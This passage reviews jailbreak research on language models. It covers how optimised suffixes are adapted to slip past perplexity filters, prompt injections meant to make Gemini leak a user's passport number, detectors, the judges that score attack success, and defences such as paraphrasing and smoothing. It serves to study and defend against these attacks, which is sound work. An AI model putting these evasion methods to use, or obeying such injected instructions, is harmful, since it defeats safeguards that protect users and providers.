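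GCG's lead over genetic AutoDAN is modest, however, and varies between models. With both attacks adapted, GCG did better on Llama-2-7B, at 24% against less than 1%, but genetic AutoDAN did better on Gemma-2-2B, at 50% against 30%. Genetic AutoDAN's result on Llama-2-7B is also far below the 60.8% that Liu and colleagues reported using different requests, a refusal-phrase check and no system prompt.

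Random search has a much larger lead, but its template is human-written, like genetic AutoDAN's starting prompt, and may account for a good part of its success. The result therefore isn't a pure comparison of optimisation with readable writing. The count of operations also leaves out the work of preparing the template. The researchers judged answers from up to ten points in each search, which gives the attack more chances than a single final prompt would. GCG uses no template, so its 24% is better evidence of what an optimiser can do alone under this limit.

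The newest models weren't the most resistant. Adapted random search succeeded on 63% of requests with Llama-2-7B and 96% with Llama-3.1-8B. The system prompt used with every model was written for Llama-2, which may have given it an advantage. Gemma-7B was the most resistant, at 45%. It often produced the target opening and then immediately refused, but only when it had the safety system prompt. The target-opening loss depends on the assumption that a model that has begun to comply will continue, which didn't hold in these cases.

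### What a loose threshold can show

The adapted suffixes still read as gibberish. On Llama-2-7B, adaptation lowered the median bigram perplexity of suffixes from random search from about 12 million to 36,045, just under the threshold. Lowering it further would not help the attack, because any suffix under the threshold passes.

The experiment therefore shows that optimisers can work within a limit loose enough to pass nearly all ordinary English, but not that they can write ordinary English or that their suffixes would get past a person or a stricter filter. The adapted suffixes had a median perplexity of 56,338 when scored by Llama-2-7B. The researchers' threshold for a windowed filter based on that model was 5,000, so most of these suffixes would have failed.

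They then adapted random search to the Llama-2 filter. On 50 requests, it succeeded 62% of the time, the same as against the bigram filter and down from 90% without a filter. But it needed about 4.5 times as much computation as against the bigram filter. Boreiko and colleagues think this extra computation gives a false sense of security. It is a nuisance when comparing attacks, but a provider may still value it, as Jain and colleagues argued.

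A tighter threshold gives more protection. When the researchers set the bigram filter to pass 95% of windows of ordinary text instead of 99.9%, random search struggled to exceed a 25% success rate on Llama-2-7B. But a 30-token prompt contains 23 windows, so this filter would probably reject many ordinary prompts too, even though overlapping windows tend to fail together.

Long inputs cause the same difficulty even at 99.9%. A pasted document of 1,000 tokens has 993 windows, so on average about one will fail. The researchers checked the filter on chatbot instructions that averaged 30 tokens, so their test doesn't measure how often it would reject long documents.

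"Ordinary text" also mostly means English here. Boreiko and colleagues translated the 300 requests into 12 languages and ran them through the filter, which had rejected only one of the English originals:

| Language | Rejected | Language | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 68.7% | Spanish | 26.3% |
| Hungarian | 60.3% | Turkish | 17.3% |
| Polish | 52.3% | Russian | 1.0% |
| Czech | 51.7% | Japanese | 0.3% |
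| French | 37.7% | Chinese | 0.0% |
| German | 29.0% | Korean | 0.0% |

The filter rejected at least 17% of requests in every language that uses the Latin alphabet, and at most 1% in the others. Rejection rates therefore follow the alphabet more closely than they follow complex word forms, which the paper connects with high rejection. One likely reason is that French or Finnish words share many tokens with English, so the counts mostly reflect how those tokens combine in English, while Russian or Korean tokens mostly occur next to others from the same language. With rejection rates this high, a service with French users could hardly deploy the filter as it stands.

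The bigram counts still help identify what a suffix consists of. On Llama-2-7B, the original random-search attack relied heavily on pairs that never occur in the trillion tokens, while the adapted attack rarely used them. On Llama-3.1-8B, even the original attack tended to use more common pairs. Boreiko and colleagues suggest that Meta may have trained this model to resist gibberish, which would force attackers to write more natural text even without a filter.

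### Perplexity in the normal range and below

Other researchers have made attacks with much lower perplexity. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* describes tests on three models trained never to write the word "purple". With a filter that scored the perplexity of the whole prompt, the models withstood every GCG suffix made without regard to the filter. The researchers then adapted the attack to exploit the averaging in whole-prompt perplexity, and the defence held in only 0%, 7% and 24% of cases on the three models.

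The paper's data suggest that a classifier based on perplexity or length could have stopped this attack, although the paper concludes that none could. Almost all the adapted prompts had lower perplexity than any ordinary prompt in the test, so requiring a minimum perplexity would have caught them, at least until the attacker adjusted. A windowed filter might also have caught them, because the suffix was as unnatural as before. The experiment is strong evidence against filters that average perplexity over the whole prompt, but much weaker evidence against perplexity filters in general.

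Lowering the perplexity limit doesn't help against attacks with normal perplexity. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) reports jailbreak prompts with perplexity similar to that of ordinary chatbot requests. The prompts came from a diffusion language model, which fills in a whole text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* reports Google's tests of readable and unreadable attacks on Gemini. The attacks were prompt injections rather than jailbreaks, with planted instructions meant to make Gemini send a user's passport number to the attacker. Without defences, the best readable prompts succeeded 82% to 98% of the time on the two versions of Gemini 1.5, and the best unreadable strings 84% to 99%. Google's filter caught only unreadable strings, so an attacker could have avoided it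 by using readable prompts and would have succeeded almost as often.

Relative to the unreadable attacks, the readable ones did much better here than in the jailbreak comparison by Boreiko and colleagues. The difference in task may explain this. An injected instruction calls for something Gemini often does legitimately, such as sending an email, so the attack doesn't have to overcome training to refuse harmful requests and may only need to be clearly written.

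On Gemini 2.0, Google again set the filter to flag 1% of harmless inputs, and the best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. Its designers hadn't needed to adapt it to the filter, because its prompts were already in natural language.

### Looking for a sustained rise in uncertainty

Readable suffixes may be identifiable by a different feature, an unusually large number of positions where many next words would read naturally. Gradient AutoDAN makes most of its progress at such positions, and other searches for readable text should produce the same pattern if they also depend on them.

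Alshaalan and Rodrigues built a detector on this idea. Perplexity depends on how improbable each actual token was, whereas their detector uses entropy, which measures how uncertain the model was before that token appeared:

$$H_t=-\sum_{v}p(v\mid x_{<t})\log p(v\mid x_{<t})$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The entropy is 0.69 if two tokens are equally likely and all others are impossible, and 4.6 if a hundred are equally likely. Choosing a more likely token lowers the perplexity but doesn't change the entropy at that position.

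Ordinary text also has positions with high entropy, so the detector responds only to a rise that lasts. It takes the median entropy over the operator's system prompt as a baseline and expresses each later value as a distance $Z_t$ from it, measured in units of the typical spread. It then keeps a running total that can't go below zero:

$$W_t=\max(0,\;W_{t-1}+Z_t-k)$$

The detector flags the prompt when the total reaches a threshold. It subtracts a constant $k$ from the total at every token, though $k$ is zero in the main experiments. This procedure, called CUSUM, dates from 1954.

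Suppose three tokens have $Z$ values of 3, −1 and −2. The total goes to 3, then 2, then back to 0, so a brief spike has no lasting effect. If every token instead has a value of 0.8, the total keeps growing. Alshaalan and Rodrigues use a threshold of 43.9 to illustrate the method on Llama-2-7B, which this total would reach at the 55th token. A 20-token suffix would need an average value of about 2.2 to reach the same threshold. The last point at which the total was zero estimates where the suffix begins.

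### How well the detector works

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested the detector on 1,012 attacks, including 200 each from GCG, gradient AutoDAN and genetic AutoDAN. The rest came from BEAST and AdvPrompter, which trains a small language model to write suffixes. They also chose 1,012 harmless prompts whose perplexities matched those of the attacks from gradient AutoDAN, BEAST and AdvPrompter. This matching deliberately made whole-prompt perplexity useless, so the test measured what a detector can find without it.

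The table compares the detector with the best windowed perplexity filter for each model. The scores are F1, which gives equal weight to precision and recall:

| Model | Best windowed perplexity | Entropy detector |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.80 | 0.85 |

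Since half the prompts were attacks, flagging every prompt would give an F1 score of 0.67, so the gains are larger than they look. But the detector is far from ready to block prompts by itself. On Llama-2-7B, about 20% of the prompts it flagged were harmless. Together with the F1 score, this implies that it caught about 84% of the attacks and flagged about 22% of the harmless prompts. By the same calculation, the best windowed filter flagged about 42% of the harmless prompts. These prompts were deliberately difficult, so both would probably flag a smaller share of harmless prompts in everyday use.

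The detector was better at locating the suffix than a perplexity window, which often straddles the boundary. None of the detector's alarms on Llama-2-7B came before the suffix began, perhaps partly because its total takes time to build up. The total rises abruptly on GCG's suffixes and more gradually on those of gradient AutoDAN and AdvPrompter.

The improvement comes mainly from adding up small deviations over many tokens, rather than from using entropy. On Llama-2-7B, Alshaalan and Rodrigues also computed the running total from the negative log-probability of each actual token, the quantity that perplexity averages. This gave an F1 score of 0.87, compared with 0.82 for entropy. Scoring tokens one at a time without a running total gave 0.73 and 0.70. The researchers kept entropy because it lets them use the system prompt as a baseline.

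The detector's lead also disappeared on unfamiliar attacks. When the researchers left out one kind of attack while choosing the threshold and then tested on it, the detector averaged an F1 of 0.45 to 0.49, and the best windowed filter averaged 0.47 to 0.51. These scores are lower partly because each test had far fewer attacks than harmless prompts, so they aren't comparable with the scores in the table. The windowed filter also had a slight advantage because the researchers picked its best width separately for each test, but there is still little sign that the running total generalises better.

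Long prompts could be another weakness. With $k$ at zero, nothing steadily pulls the total down, so it can drift upwards by chance. If the $Z$ values of a harmless prompt were independent, with a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, the highest total over 2,000 tokens would average about 56, which is above 43.9. Raising $k$ to 0.5 counteracts this drift, but it reduced the F1 score on every model and put the detector behind windowed perplexity on both Vicuna models.

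Alshaalan and Rodrigues suggest using the detector to decide which prompts to send to a guard model, a slower classifier that screens for harmful content. In a stream of 17,297 prompts, of which 4.2% were attacks, this cut calls to the guard model by 17% to 22% at the threshold with the best F1 score, and by 34% to 42% at another threshold with nearly the same score. But all the attacks in this stream had suffixes. A prompt from PAIR has no suffix and may cause no lasting rise in entropy, so the detector could fail to send it to the guard model.

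The detector requires the model's token probabilities, which a provider has but an outside company using a commercial chatbot may not. An attacker with the weights can compute them too. Alshaalan and Rodrigues acknowledge that attackers may design suffixes to keep the change in entropy small, but all five kinds of attack in their benchmark predate the detector. The bigram filter stopped nearly all of GCG's prompts until Boreiko and colleagues let the attack check candidates against it.

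## How success is judged and why reported rates differ

Genetic AutoDAN succeeded on 60.8% of requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat in its own paper. Four months later, *HarmBench* reported a 0.5% success rate for the same attack on the same model, or two requests out of 400. Sending the harmful requests without any attack succeeded slightly more often, at 0.8%.

### From 60.8% to 0.5%

The two tests used different requests, different judges and probably different models to rewrite the prompts. The system prompt and the starting text may also have differed. The requests are the easiest of these to check, because HarmBench reports separate results for three kinds:

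| Requests | Genetic AutoDAN, Vicuna-7B | Genetic AutoDAN, Llama-2-7B-Chat | GCG, Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (520), original paper | 97.7% | 60.8% | 45.4% |
| HarmBench, all (400) | 66.0% | 0.5% | 32.5% |
| HarmBench, standard (200) | 89.5% | 0.5% | 34.5% |
| HarmBench, with context (100) | 84.0% | 1.0% | 58.0% |
| HarmBench, copyright (100) | 1.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% |

The standard requests resemble AdvBench's. The contextual requests include a passage of text that the model has to use. The copyright requests ask for the text of books or song lyrics. An attack using them counts as successful only if the answer contains that text, so it can't succeed against a model that never memorised it.

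On Vicuna, the mix of requests explains most of the gap. The attack's success rate on the standard requests is within about eight percentage points of the original result, and the copyright requests lower the overall rate. On Llama-2, the success rate is 0.5% even on the standard requests.

The choice of judge can't explain much of the Llama-2 gap either. Liu and colleagues reported a rate of 65.6% with GPT-4 as the judge. If GPT-4 overcounted by the same ratio as in their comparison with human judges, the corrected rate would still be about 38%.

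To save money, HarmBench replaced the commercial models that some attacks rely on with the open model Mixtral, and it acknowledges that this can weaken an attack. But genetic AutoDAN should still work without GPT-4, since the simpler version of the attack succeeded on 33% of requests with Llama-2 when it started from random synonym swaps instead of GPT-4's rewrites. HarmBench's version of genetic AutoDAN also works well in general, beating GCG on ten of the 19 models where the benchmark tested both.

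The most likely explanation for the gap is a system prompt, which the original tests of Llama-2 did not use. Boreiko and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B with Meta's safety prompt, using HarmBench's requests and classifier. Genetic AutoDAN succeeded on less than 1% of requests, and GCG on 24%. In HarmBench's results, too, GCG loses some of its success and genetic AutoDAN loses nearly all of it. If HarmBench's runs included such a prompt, that would be enough to explain the gap.

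None of these studies changed one factor at a time, so the starting text could also have contributed. Liu and colleagues found that it made a 14-point difference on Llama-2, which is substantial but far less than 60 points.

Llama-2 is also unusual. Across all the open models in HarmBench, genetic AutoDAN averaged a 52.7% success rate and GCG 54.3%. The later version of Liu and colleagues' paper cites HarmBench as evidence that AutoDAN works on most current models, which is a fair reading of the table.

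### Four kinds of judge

The oldest method counts an attack as a success if the answer contains no phrase from a list of refusals. This takes little computation and gives the same result every time, but the result depends on how much of the answer is checked. HarmBench found that changing the number of tokens the model generates can change the success rate by up to 30%. A longer answer is more likely to include a warning with a phrase on the list. Earlier papers had no standard length, so HarmBench fixed it at 512 tokens.

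A language model can make the decision instead. Besides GPT-4, Liu and colleagues tried four other models as judges on the 50 answers that people had labelled, asking each whether the text was essentially answering the question rather than refusing:

| Judge | Answers counted as successes | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of five people | 14% | n/a |
| Refusal phrases | 14% | 76% |
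| Vicuna-33B | 22% | 76% |
| GPT-4 | 24% | 90% |
| Llama-2-13B | 34% | 56% |
| Wizard-Vicuna-30B | 36% | 74% |
| GPT-3.5 | 74% | 24% |

Success rates ranged from 22% to 74% when different models judged the same answers using the same question. Liu and colleagues counted an attack as a success whenever OpenAI's content filter blocked the judge's reply. This rule may explain part of GPT-3.5's result, because the judge's input always included the harmful request, which could trigger the filter. However, they applied the same rule to GPT-4.

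HarmBench judges success with a version of Llama-2-13B trained to classify answers, given both the request and the answer. Its developers started from detailed written criteria. An answer must be a clear, substantial instance of what was requested, and merely discussing the subject doesn't count. Answers with warnings or mistakes can still count as successes. For example, an attack succeeds if the request is for a program and the model writes one that doesn't run. The researchers chose to count flawed answers so that a model wouldn't look safe just because it was incompetent.

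StrongREJECT, a measure from 2024, gives a grade instead of a yes or no. A language model first decides whether the answer is a refusal, then rates how convincing and how specific it is. With both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the grade is

$$(1-r)\cdot\frac{c+s}{2}$$

where $r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, $c$ is the rating for convincingness and $s$ the rating for specificity.

Suppose someone has jailbroken the model that refuses to give pancake recipes, and it produces one of these answers:

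- **A:** "I'm sorry, I'm not supposed to share this. Whisk 200 g of flour with two eggs and 400 ml of milk, then fry ladlefuls in butter."
- **B:** "Sure, here is a pancake recipe! Pancakes are a wonderful breakfast, and every family has its own way of making them."
- **C:** "Sure, here is a pancake recipe. Whisk 200 g of salt with two eggs and 400 ml of milk, then fry ladlefuls in butter."

The four judges would probably decide as follows:

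| Answer | Refusal phrases | Model asked "answering or refusing?" | HarmBench's criteria | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | failure | success | success | 1.00 |
| B | success | success | failure | 0.25 |
| C | success | success | success | 0.63 |

Checking for refusal phrases and applying HarmBench's criteria both give a success rate of two out of three, but they classify A and B differently. Two judges can therefore produce the same rate while differing on most of the answers. StrongREJECT gives C a lower score for being unconvincing, but it cannot test the recipe. If the wrong ingredient were less obvious than salt, C could get full marks.

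### How often judges agree with people

For *HarmBench*, people labelled about 600 answers from many attacks and models according to the written criteria. The researchers also built three sets of trick answers. In the first, the model begins by refusing and then complies. The second contains harmless paragraphs on unrelated subjects, and the third contains harmful answers to some other request. The table gives each judge's agreement with the human labels and its accuracy on the trick answers:

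| Judge | Agreement with people | Refuses, then complies | Harmless and unrelated | Harmful but unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 69.9% | 45.2% | 28.2% | 35.2% |
| Llama Guard | 66.9% | 50.8% | 99.0% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4 with PAIR's instructions | 88.4% | 89.0% | 100.0% | 78.7% |
| HarmBench's classifier | 93.2% | 95.7% | 98.0% | 93.4% |

Llama Guard, a model that Meta trained to flag unsafe content, correctly classifies a harmless paragraph as harmless. It is less reliable when an answer is harmful but unrelated to the request, because Meta built it to detect harm, not to check whether the model did what the user asked.

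The 93.2% figure is probably somewhat too high, because the classifier learned from GPT-4's labels and the researchers tuned GPT-4's instructions to match these same human labels.

The developers of gradient AutoDAN checked their results in a similar way, labelling 600 answers by hand, and found that checking for refusal phrases had overstated the success rate by 9 to 15 percentage points. An error of that size makes little difference to a rate of 90%, but even 9 points would nearly double the 10.5% success rate that human labelling gave for the attack on GPT-4.

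Errors of this kind matter most on the models that are hardest to attack. If an attack really succeeds at rate $p$, and the judge accepts a share $a$ of the real successes and a share $f$ of the failures, the measured rate is

$$\hat p = a\,p+f\,(1-p)$$

A good judge that counts 90% of successful attacks and 6% of failed ones as successful would measure a true success rate of 50% as 48%. It would measure a true rate of 1% as 6.8%, and about 87% of those apparent successes would be mistakes. A reported success rate of a few percent on a well-defended model may therefore mostly reflect the judge's errors. Franco's requirement that four of five judges agree is a reasonable response.

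An attack can also overfit to its judge. Genetic AutoDAN's search stops when the answer contains no phrase from a list of refusals, and the original paper's main measure of success uses the same list. HarmBench points out that PAIR and TAP also used one judge both to guide the search and to grade the result. It provides a second classifier for use during the search, so that attackers don't optimise against the classifier that decides the final score. This helps, but the two classifiers aren't fully independent. The second made 51 mistakes on the hand-labelled answers, and the main one made 26 of the same mistakes.

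### Judges under test in 2026

Most judges, including HarmBench, are tested mainly by the people who made them. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on the same hand-labelled answers. Five of them give instructions to a general-purpose language model, and Mu used the same open model for all five so that differences in their results would come from the instructions and procedure.

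One set, JailbreakQR, contains 400 answers from four older models, including refusals. The other, JailMeter-Eva, contains 330 answers from GPT-4o mini, with obvious refusals removed. People judged only 73 of those 330 to be successful jailbreaks. The oldest method, which counts an answer as a success if it contains no refusal phrase, would have counted essentially all of them, overstating the number of successes by a factor of about 4.5.

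The most accurate judge on both sets was JADES, which breaks a request into smaller questions and grades how well the answer deals with each one:

| Judge | Accuracy, JailbreakQR | Accuracy, JailMeter-Eva |
|---|---|---|
| JADES | 92.3% | 95.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 89.5% | 93.0% |

HarmBench's classifier came third on both sets, with 88.3% on JailbreakQR. JADES also had the lowest false positive rate, counting 5.8% of failed attacks as successes on one set and 3.9% on the other. Its good result on JailbreakQR isn't surprising, since its developers created that set, but they had no part in JailMeter-Eva. Mu concludes that judges do better when they follow a structured procedure than when they give a single overall verdict.

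JailbreakQR and JailMeter-Eva define success differently. Mu counted partly successful answers in JailbreakQR as successes, whereas JailMeter-Eva requires a complete answer. A judge that accepts partial answers will therefore appear more accurate on JailbreakQR. JailbreakBench's judge, which gives a single verdict, was 85.5% accurate on JailMeter-Eva, but more than a third of the answers it accepted were failures.

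Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, created JailMeter-Eva to test their own judge. The judge extracts the parts of an answer that bear on the original request, checks repeatedly that the extract is relevant and free of padding, and then judges only what is left. It was 97.3% accurate, compared with 87.9% for a single verdict on the full answer.

Huang and colleagues also tested StrongREJECT on these answers, and their results were very different from Mu's. Its accuracy was 80.9%, only three points above the 77.9% a judge would get by marking every answer as a failed attack. It recognised only about a quarter of the real successes. Huang and colleagues blame StrongREJECT's criteria, which they consider too abstract. But Mu also used StrongREJECT's published instructions, and found it the second-best judge.

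The main known difference is the model used as the judge. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, while Mu used a version of Qwen without safety training so that the judge wouldn't refuse to assess harmful text. A name such as "StrongREJECT" therefore identifies a measurement only if the paper also names the judge model. Mu's finding about structured procedures may hold for one model but not another.

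Huang and colleagues used a smaller version of their judge to re-test 11 jailbreak methods on 12 models from Meta and OpenAI. Some methods did far worse than their original papers had reported, particularly those that reword or split up the request. Rewording often changed what the request asked for, so the model answered a question that the attacker hadn't meant to ask.

### A rate of 57.7% and a score of 0.25

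AutoDAN-Turbo's average results look contradictory at first. HarmBench's classifier counted 57.7% of its attacks as successes, but the answers averaged only 0.25 on StrongREJECT.

The first number is the share of requests on which the model made a real attempt, and the second is the average grade of all answers, including refusals. The answers that HarmBench's classifier accepted averaged at most about 0.43, and they averaged that much only if every rejected answer scored zero.

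An average of 0.43 could mean that most of the accepted answers were mediocre, or that some were very good and the rest nearly worthless. The average doesn't show which, and the difference matters to anyone worried about misuse. Either way, the two figures are compatible, because a model can try to comply without being able to give a very useful answer, and many of the target models were small and are now a few years old.

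HarmBench's rate better measures whether safety training withstood the attack. StrongREJECT comes closer to measuring what the attacker gained, but its score depends on how an answer reads, as the salty pancakes example shows.

### How many attempts

Success rates also depend on how often the attacker may try. If each attempt has the same chance $p$ of working, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts works is

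$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If attempts are independent, an attack that works 5% of the time has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 99% chance in a hundred.

Papers count attempts in different ways. HarmBench averages over all the prompts a method produces, so its 39.0% for human-written jailbreaks on Vicuna-7B is the average for a collection of templates. Someone who tried every template on each request would succeed more often. The highest figures that Zou and colleagues report for GCG, and Guo and colleagues for gradient AutoDAN, already allow for several tries, so comparing them directly with HarmBench's averages makes little sense.

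The formula is usually too pessimistic for the defender, because some requests are much harder than others. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, studies attacks that make many random changes to the same request, and averages over requests of unequal difficulty:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(N)=\big\langle\,1-(1-p_b)^N\,\big\rangle_b$$

Here $p_b$ is the chance that one random variation of request $b$ works, $N$ is the number of variations, and the angle brackets stand for the average over all requests.

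If every request has a 5% chance of success per attempt, ten attempts succeed on 40% of requests and a hundred attempts succeed on 99%. If half the requests have a 10% chance and the other half never work, the average is still 5%, but ten attempts succeed on only 33% of requests and a hundred attempts on 50%. For the same average chance, unequal difficulty lowers the success rate for repeated attempts.

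Biroli fitted a model of this kind to five open models with three to nine billion parameters. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a request one standard deviation harder than average takes about six times as many attempts. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the factor is less than two. An attacker with a large budget would therefore run into stubborn requests sooner on the first model, even if the two had the same success rate on a single attempt. (The experiments can't show which model is safer, because Biroli adjusted the strength of the random changes for each one.)

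The success rate also depends on whether the attacker varies the prompt between attempts. Suppose one rewording in ten always works on a certain request and the other nine never do. Trying ten different rewordings will succeed about 65% of the time, but sending a single rewording ten times will succeed only 10% of the time, because every attempt has the same result. HarmBench takes the model's most probable token at every step, so sending the same prompt again produces the same answer.

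Biroli's formula doesn't cover AutoDAN, GCG or PAIR, because their attempts build on earlier ones. Such a search may do better than independent attempts by learning from earlier results, or worse by getting stuck on variations of the same bad prompt. The only way to find out how well these attacks would do with a larger budget is to run them with one. A success rate reported without the number of attempts gives little indication of how much work an attacker would need.

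### Whether the answers are any good

None of these judges checks whether the answer is correct. Checking answers to harmful requests would be difficult and often dangerous, so researchers have used harmless questions with known answers. In 2025, Nikolić, Sun, Zhang and Tramèr trained models to refuse questions on subjects such as mathematics and biology, jailbroke them, and marked the answers. They called the loss of accuracy the "jailbreak tax". This and related studies suggested that the loss could be large, particularly with complicated jailbreaks that give the model a lot to do besides answering the question.

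In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic found that the jailbreak tax shrinks as models improve. They applied 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced outside testers, to five Claude models and tested the models on multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the questions and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

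| Model | Accuracy lost, share of normal accuracy | Accuracy lost, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.1% | 20.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 7.7% | 7.1 |

Jailbroken Opus 4.6 did better on every test than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. Weak models' scores fell most with jailbreaks that disguise the request in a cipher, often because the models couldn't decode it. Role-play and similar methods lowered scores by only a few percent on every model above Haiku, and GCG's suffixes barely lowered them even on Haiku.

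The tax also rose with the number of tokens that a jailbreak added. Once Daniel Zhu and colleagues controlled for length, perplexity didn't predict the tax. A small amount of gibberish therefore doesn't seem to make a model's answers much worse. The study doesn't cover the AutoDAN attacks, but if the same holds for them, making a prompt readable wouldn't improve the answers, and genetic AutoDAN's long prompts might worsen them slightly more than GCG's short suffixes do.

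The two results can both be right, since the later study found that jailbreaking made its weakest model's answers considerably worse. They may also help explain a disagreement about model size. HarmBench found no link between size and resistance within a model family, while Huang and colleagues found that small models sometimes resisted better because they lost track of complicated jailbreaks and gave incoherent answers. HarmBench counts an attempt to comply as a success, but Huang and colleagues count only complete answers, so a less capable model looks safer by their measure until its abilities improve.

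Daniel Zhu and colleagues therefore advise developers not to rely on jailbroken answers being poor when arguing that a model is safe. This is sensible advice, although multiple-choice questions are a limited test, because picking the right option is easier than writing out a long procedure without mistakes. The jailbreaks reduced performance more on questions that needed more reasoning, and in a preliminary test on a task with many steps, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals lost 40% of its performance under a subset of the jailbreaks.

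## Defences that do not depend on fluency

A perplexity filter can't catch a jailbreak prompt that reads like ordinary text. A defender can still change the prompt before the model receives it, train the model to refuse more reliably, or have a separate classifier check the prompt or the answer. None of these methods relies on detecting gibberish, but some still work much better against it than against readable prompts.

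### Paraphrasing the prompt

A paraphrasing defence has a second language model restate the user's prompt, and the protected model answers only the restated version. Jain and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5 as the paraphraser and GCG as the attack:

| Model | Attack, no defence | Attack, paraphrased | Request alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
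| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing removed nearly all of the suffix's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. It helped little on Alpaca, because Alpaca answers most harmful requests without any attack and a paraphrased harmful request is still harmful. The small gain on Alpaca came from the paraphraser, GPT-3.5, which sometimes refused to paraphrase the request. An attack therefore also has to get past the paraphraser's safety training.

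GCG chooses each token for its exact effect on the probability of the target opening. The resulting string of unrelated tokens has almost no meaning for a paraphraser to preserve, so the paraphraser usually drops it. A readable prompt works at least partly through its meaning, so a better paraphraser will preserve more of the attack. For example, if a prompt asks for the forbidden pancake recipe as a scene in a play about a cook, a faithful paraphrase will keep the play and the cook.

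This fits the test by Liu and colleagues, in which most of genetic AutoDAN's prompts still worked after paraphrasing and most of GCG's did not. Genetic AutoDAN still lost almost a third of its successes. The exact choice of some near-synonyms may have mattered, or GPT-3.5 may have refused to paraphrase some prompts.

Paraphrasing gives ordinary users worse answers. Scores on AlpacaEval fell by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. Part of the loss may come from cases where GPT-3.5 answered the instruction instead of paraphrasing it, and Vicuna then thanked the user for the information. A better paraphraser could avoid that, but rewording can also lose details that matter. Jain and colleagues suspect that the loss would be greater for prompts that teach the model a task through examples. Paraphrasing only the prompts that a perplexity filter flags would reduce the loss, but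 readable jailbreaks would then reach the model unchanged.

The paraphraser is also a language model and can itself be attacked. Using GCG, Jain and colleagues found an input that made Llama-2-7B-Chat, acting as the paraphraser, output a chosen ten-token adversarial string exactly. They needed the paraphraser's weights, and the attack would be harder against a secret paraphraser. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) raises the same concern about any defence that relies on a second model, which adds computation and may need defending too.

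### Random changes and a vote

*SmoothLLM* (2023) makes $N$ copies of a prompt and randomly changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each. The model answers every copy, and a judge decides which answers are jailbreaks. If $b_j$ is 1 when the answer to copy $j$ is a jailbreak and 0 otherwise, the share of jailbreaks is

$$s=\frac{b_1+b_2+\dots+b_N}{N}$$

The result of the vote is "jailbreak" if $s$ exceeds a threshold, normally one half. The user receives one of the answers that agree with the result.

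The method's guarantee depends on the attack being fragile. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) calls a suffix $k$-unstable if it fails whenever at least $k$ of its characters have changed. If a suffix of 100 characters is 5-unstable, changing any ten of them will break it. A readable prompt may be much less fragile, since a language model can usually understand a sentence with a few typos.

Voting magnifies this difference. Suppose the defence makes ten copies and each has an independent 20% chance of producing a jailbreak. The chance that at least six produce one is 0.6%. If each copy instead has an 80% chance, because the prompt still works despite most typing errors, the chance of a harmful majority is 97%, so voting makes a harmful answer more likely than using a single altered copy would.

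*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) reports that random character changes work well against GCG and moderately well against PAIR, but lower the quality of normal answers too much. The paper instead proposes changes that preserve meaning. These should affect normal answers less, but they can also preserve a persuasive framing, as paraphrasing does.

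The method also runs the model $N$ times for every prompt and needs a judge for the vote. A judge accurate enough for this could instead check one answer to the original prompt.

Jain and colleagues tested a milder change that keeps the text but splits it into different tokens. For example, the model might receive "studying" as "study" and "ing". A tokenizer builds tokens by merging shorter pieces, and the researchers randomly skipped 40% of the merges. GCG's success rate fell from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco. But Vicuna also answered 11% of harmful requests that had no suffix, up from 6%, perhaps because its safety training had covered only the usual tokens. A readable prompt means the same thing however it is split, so there is little reason to expect this method to stop one.

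### Training on attacks

Adversarial training adds attacks to a model's training data so that the model learns to respond correctly to them. It is a standard defence for image classifiers, which take little computation to attack, but creating a single GCG suffix to attack a language model can take hours.

Jain and colleagues trained Alpaca further, using harmful prompts that people had written during earlier safety tests in 20% of the training steps, with a refusal as the correct answer. The share of plain harmful requests the model answered fell from 95% to 89%. With a GCG suffix added to the requests, the share fell only from 96% to 95%. The researchers also tried training the model away from the harmful answers in the data, but it then repeated the same word in reply to almost everything.

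Liu and colleagues applied the first version of this training to Vicuna. GCG's success rate fell from 97% to 94%, and genetic AutoDAN's from 97% to 93%. Neither group trained on the attacks it tested, so the results show only that training on a modest number of ordinary refusals doesn't protect a model against optimised prompts.

In *Logit-Gap Steering*, Li and Liu (2025) trained two models to resist four adversarial suffixes, then tested them on four others of the same kind. The new suffixes still worked on 63.8% of requests to the model with half a billion parameters, but on only 1.5% of requests to the model with seven billion. On the larger model, a new search found no suffix that worked, and refusals of harmless prompts rose only to 1.7%. The larger model seems to have learned something more general than the four suffixes, but the researchers tried only one training set-up.

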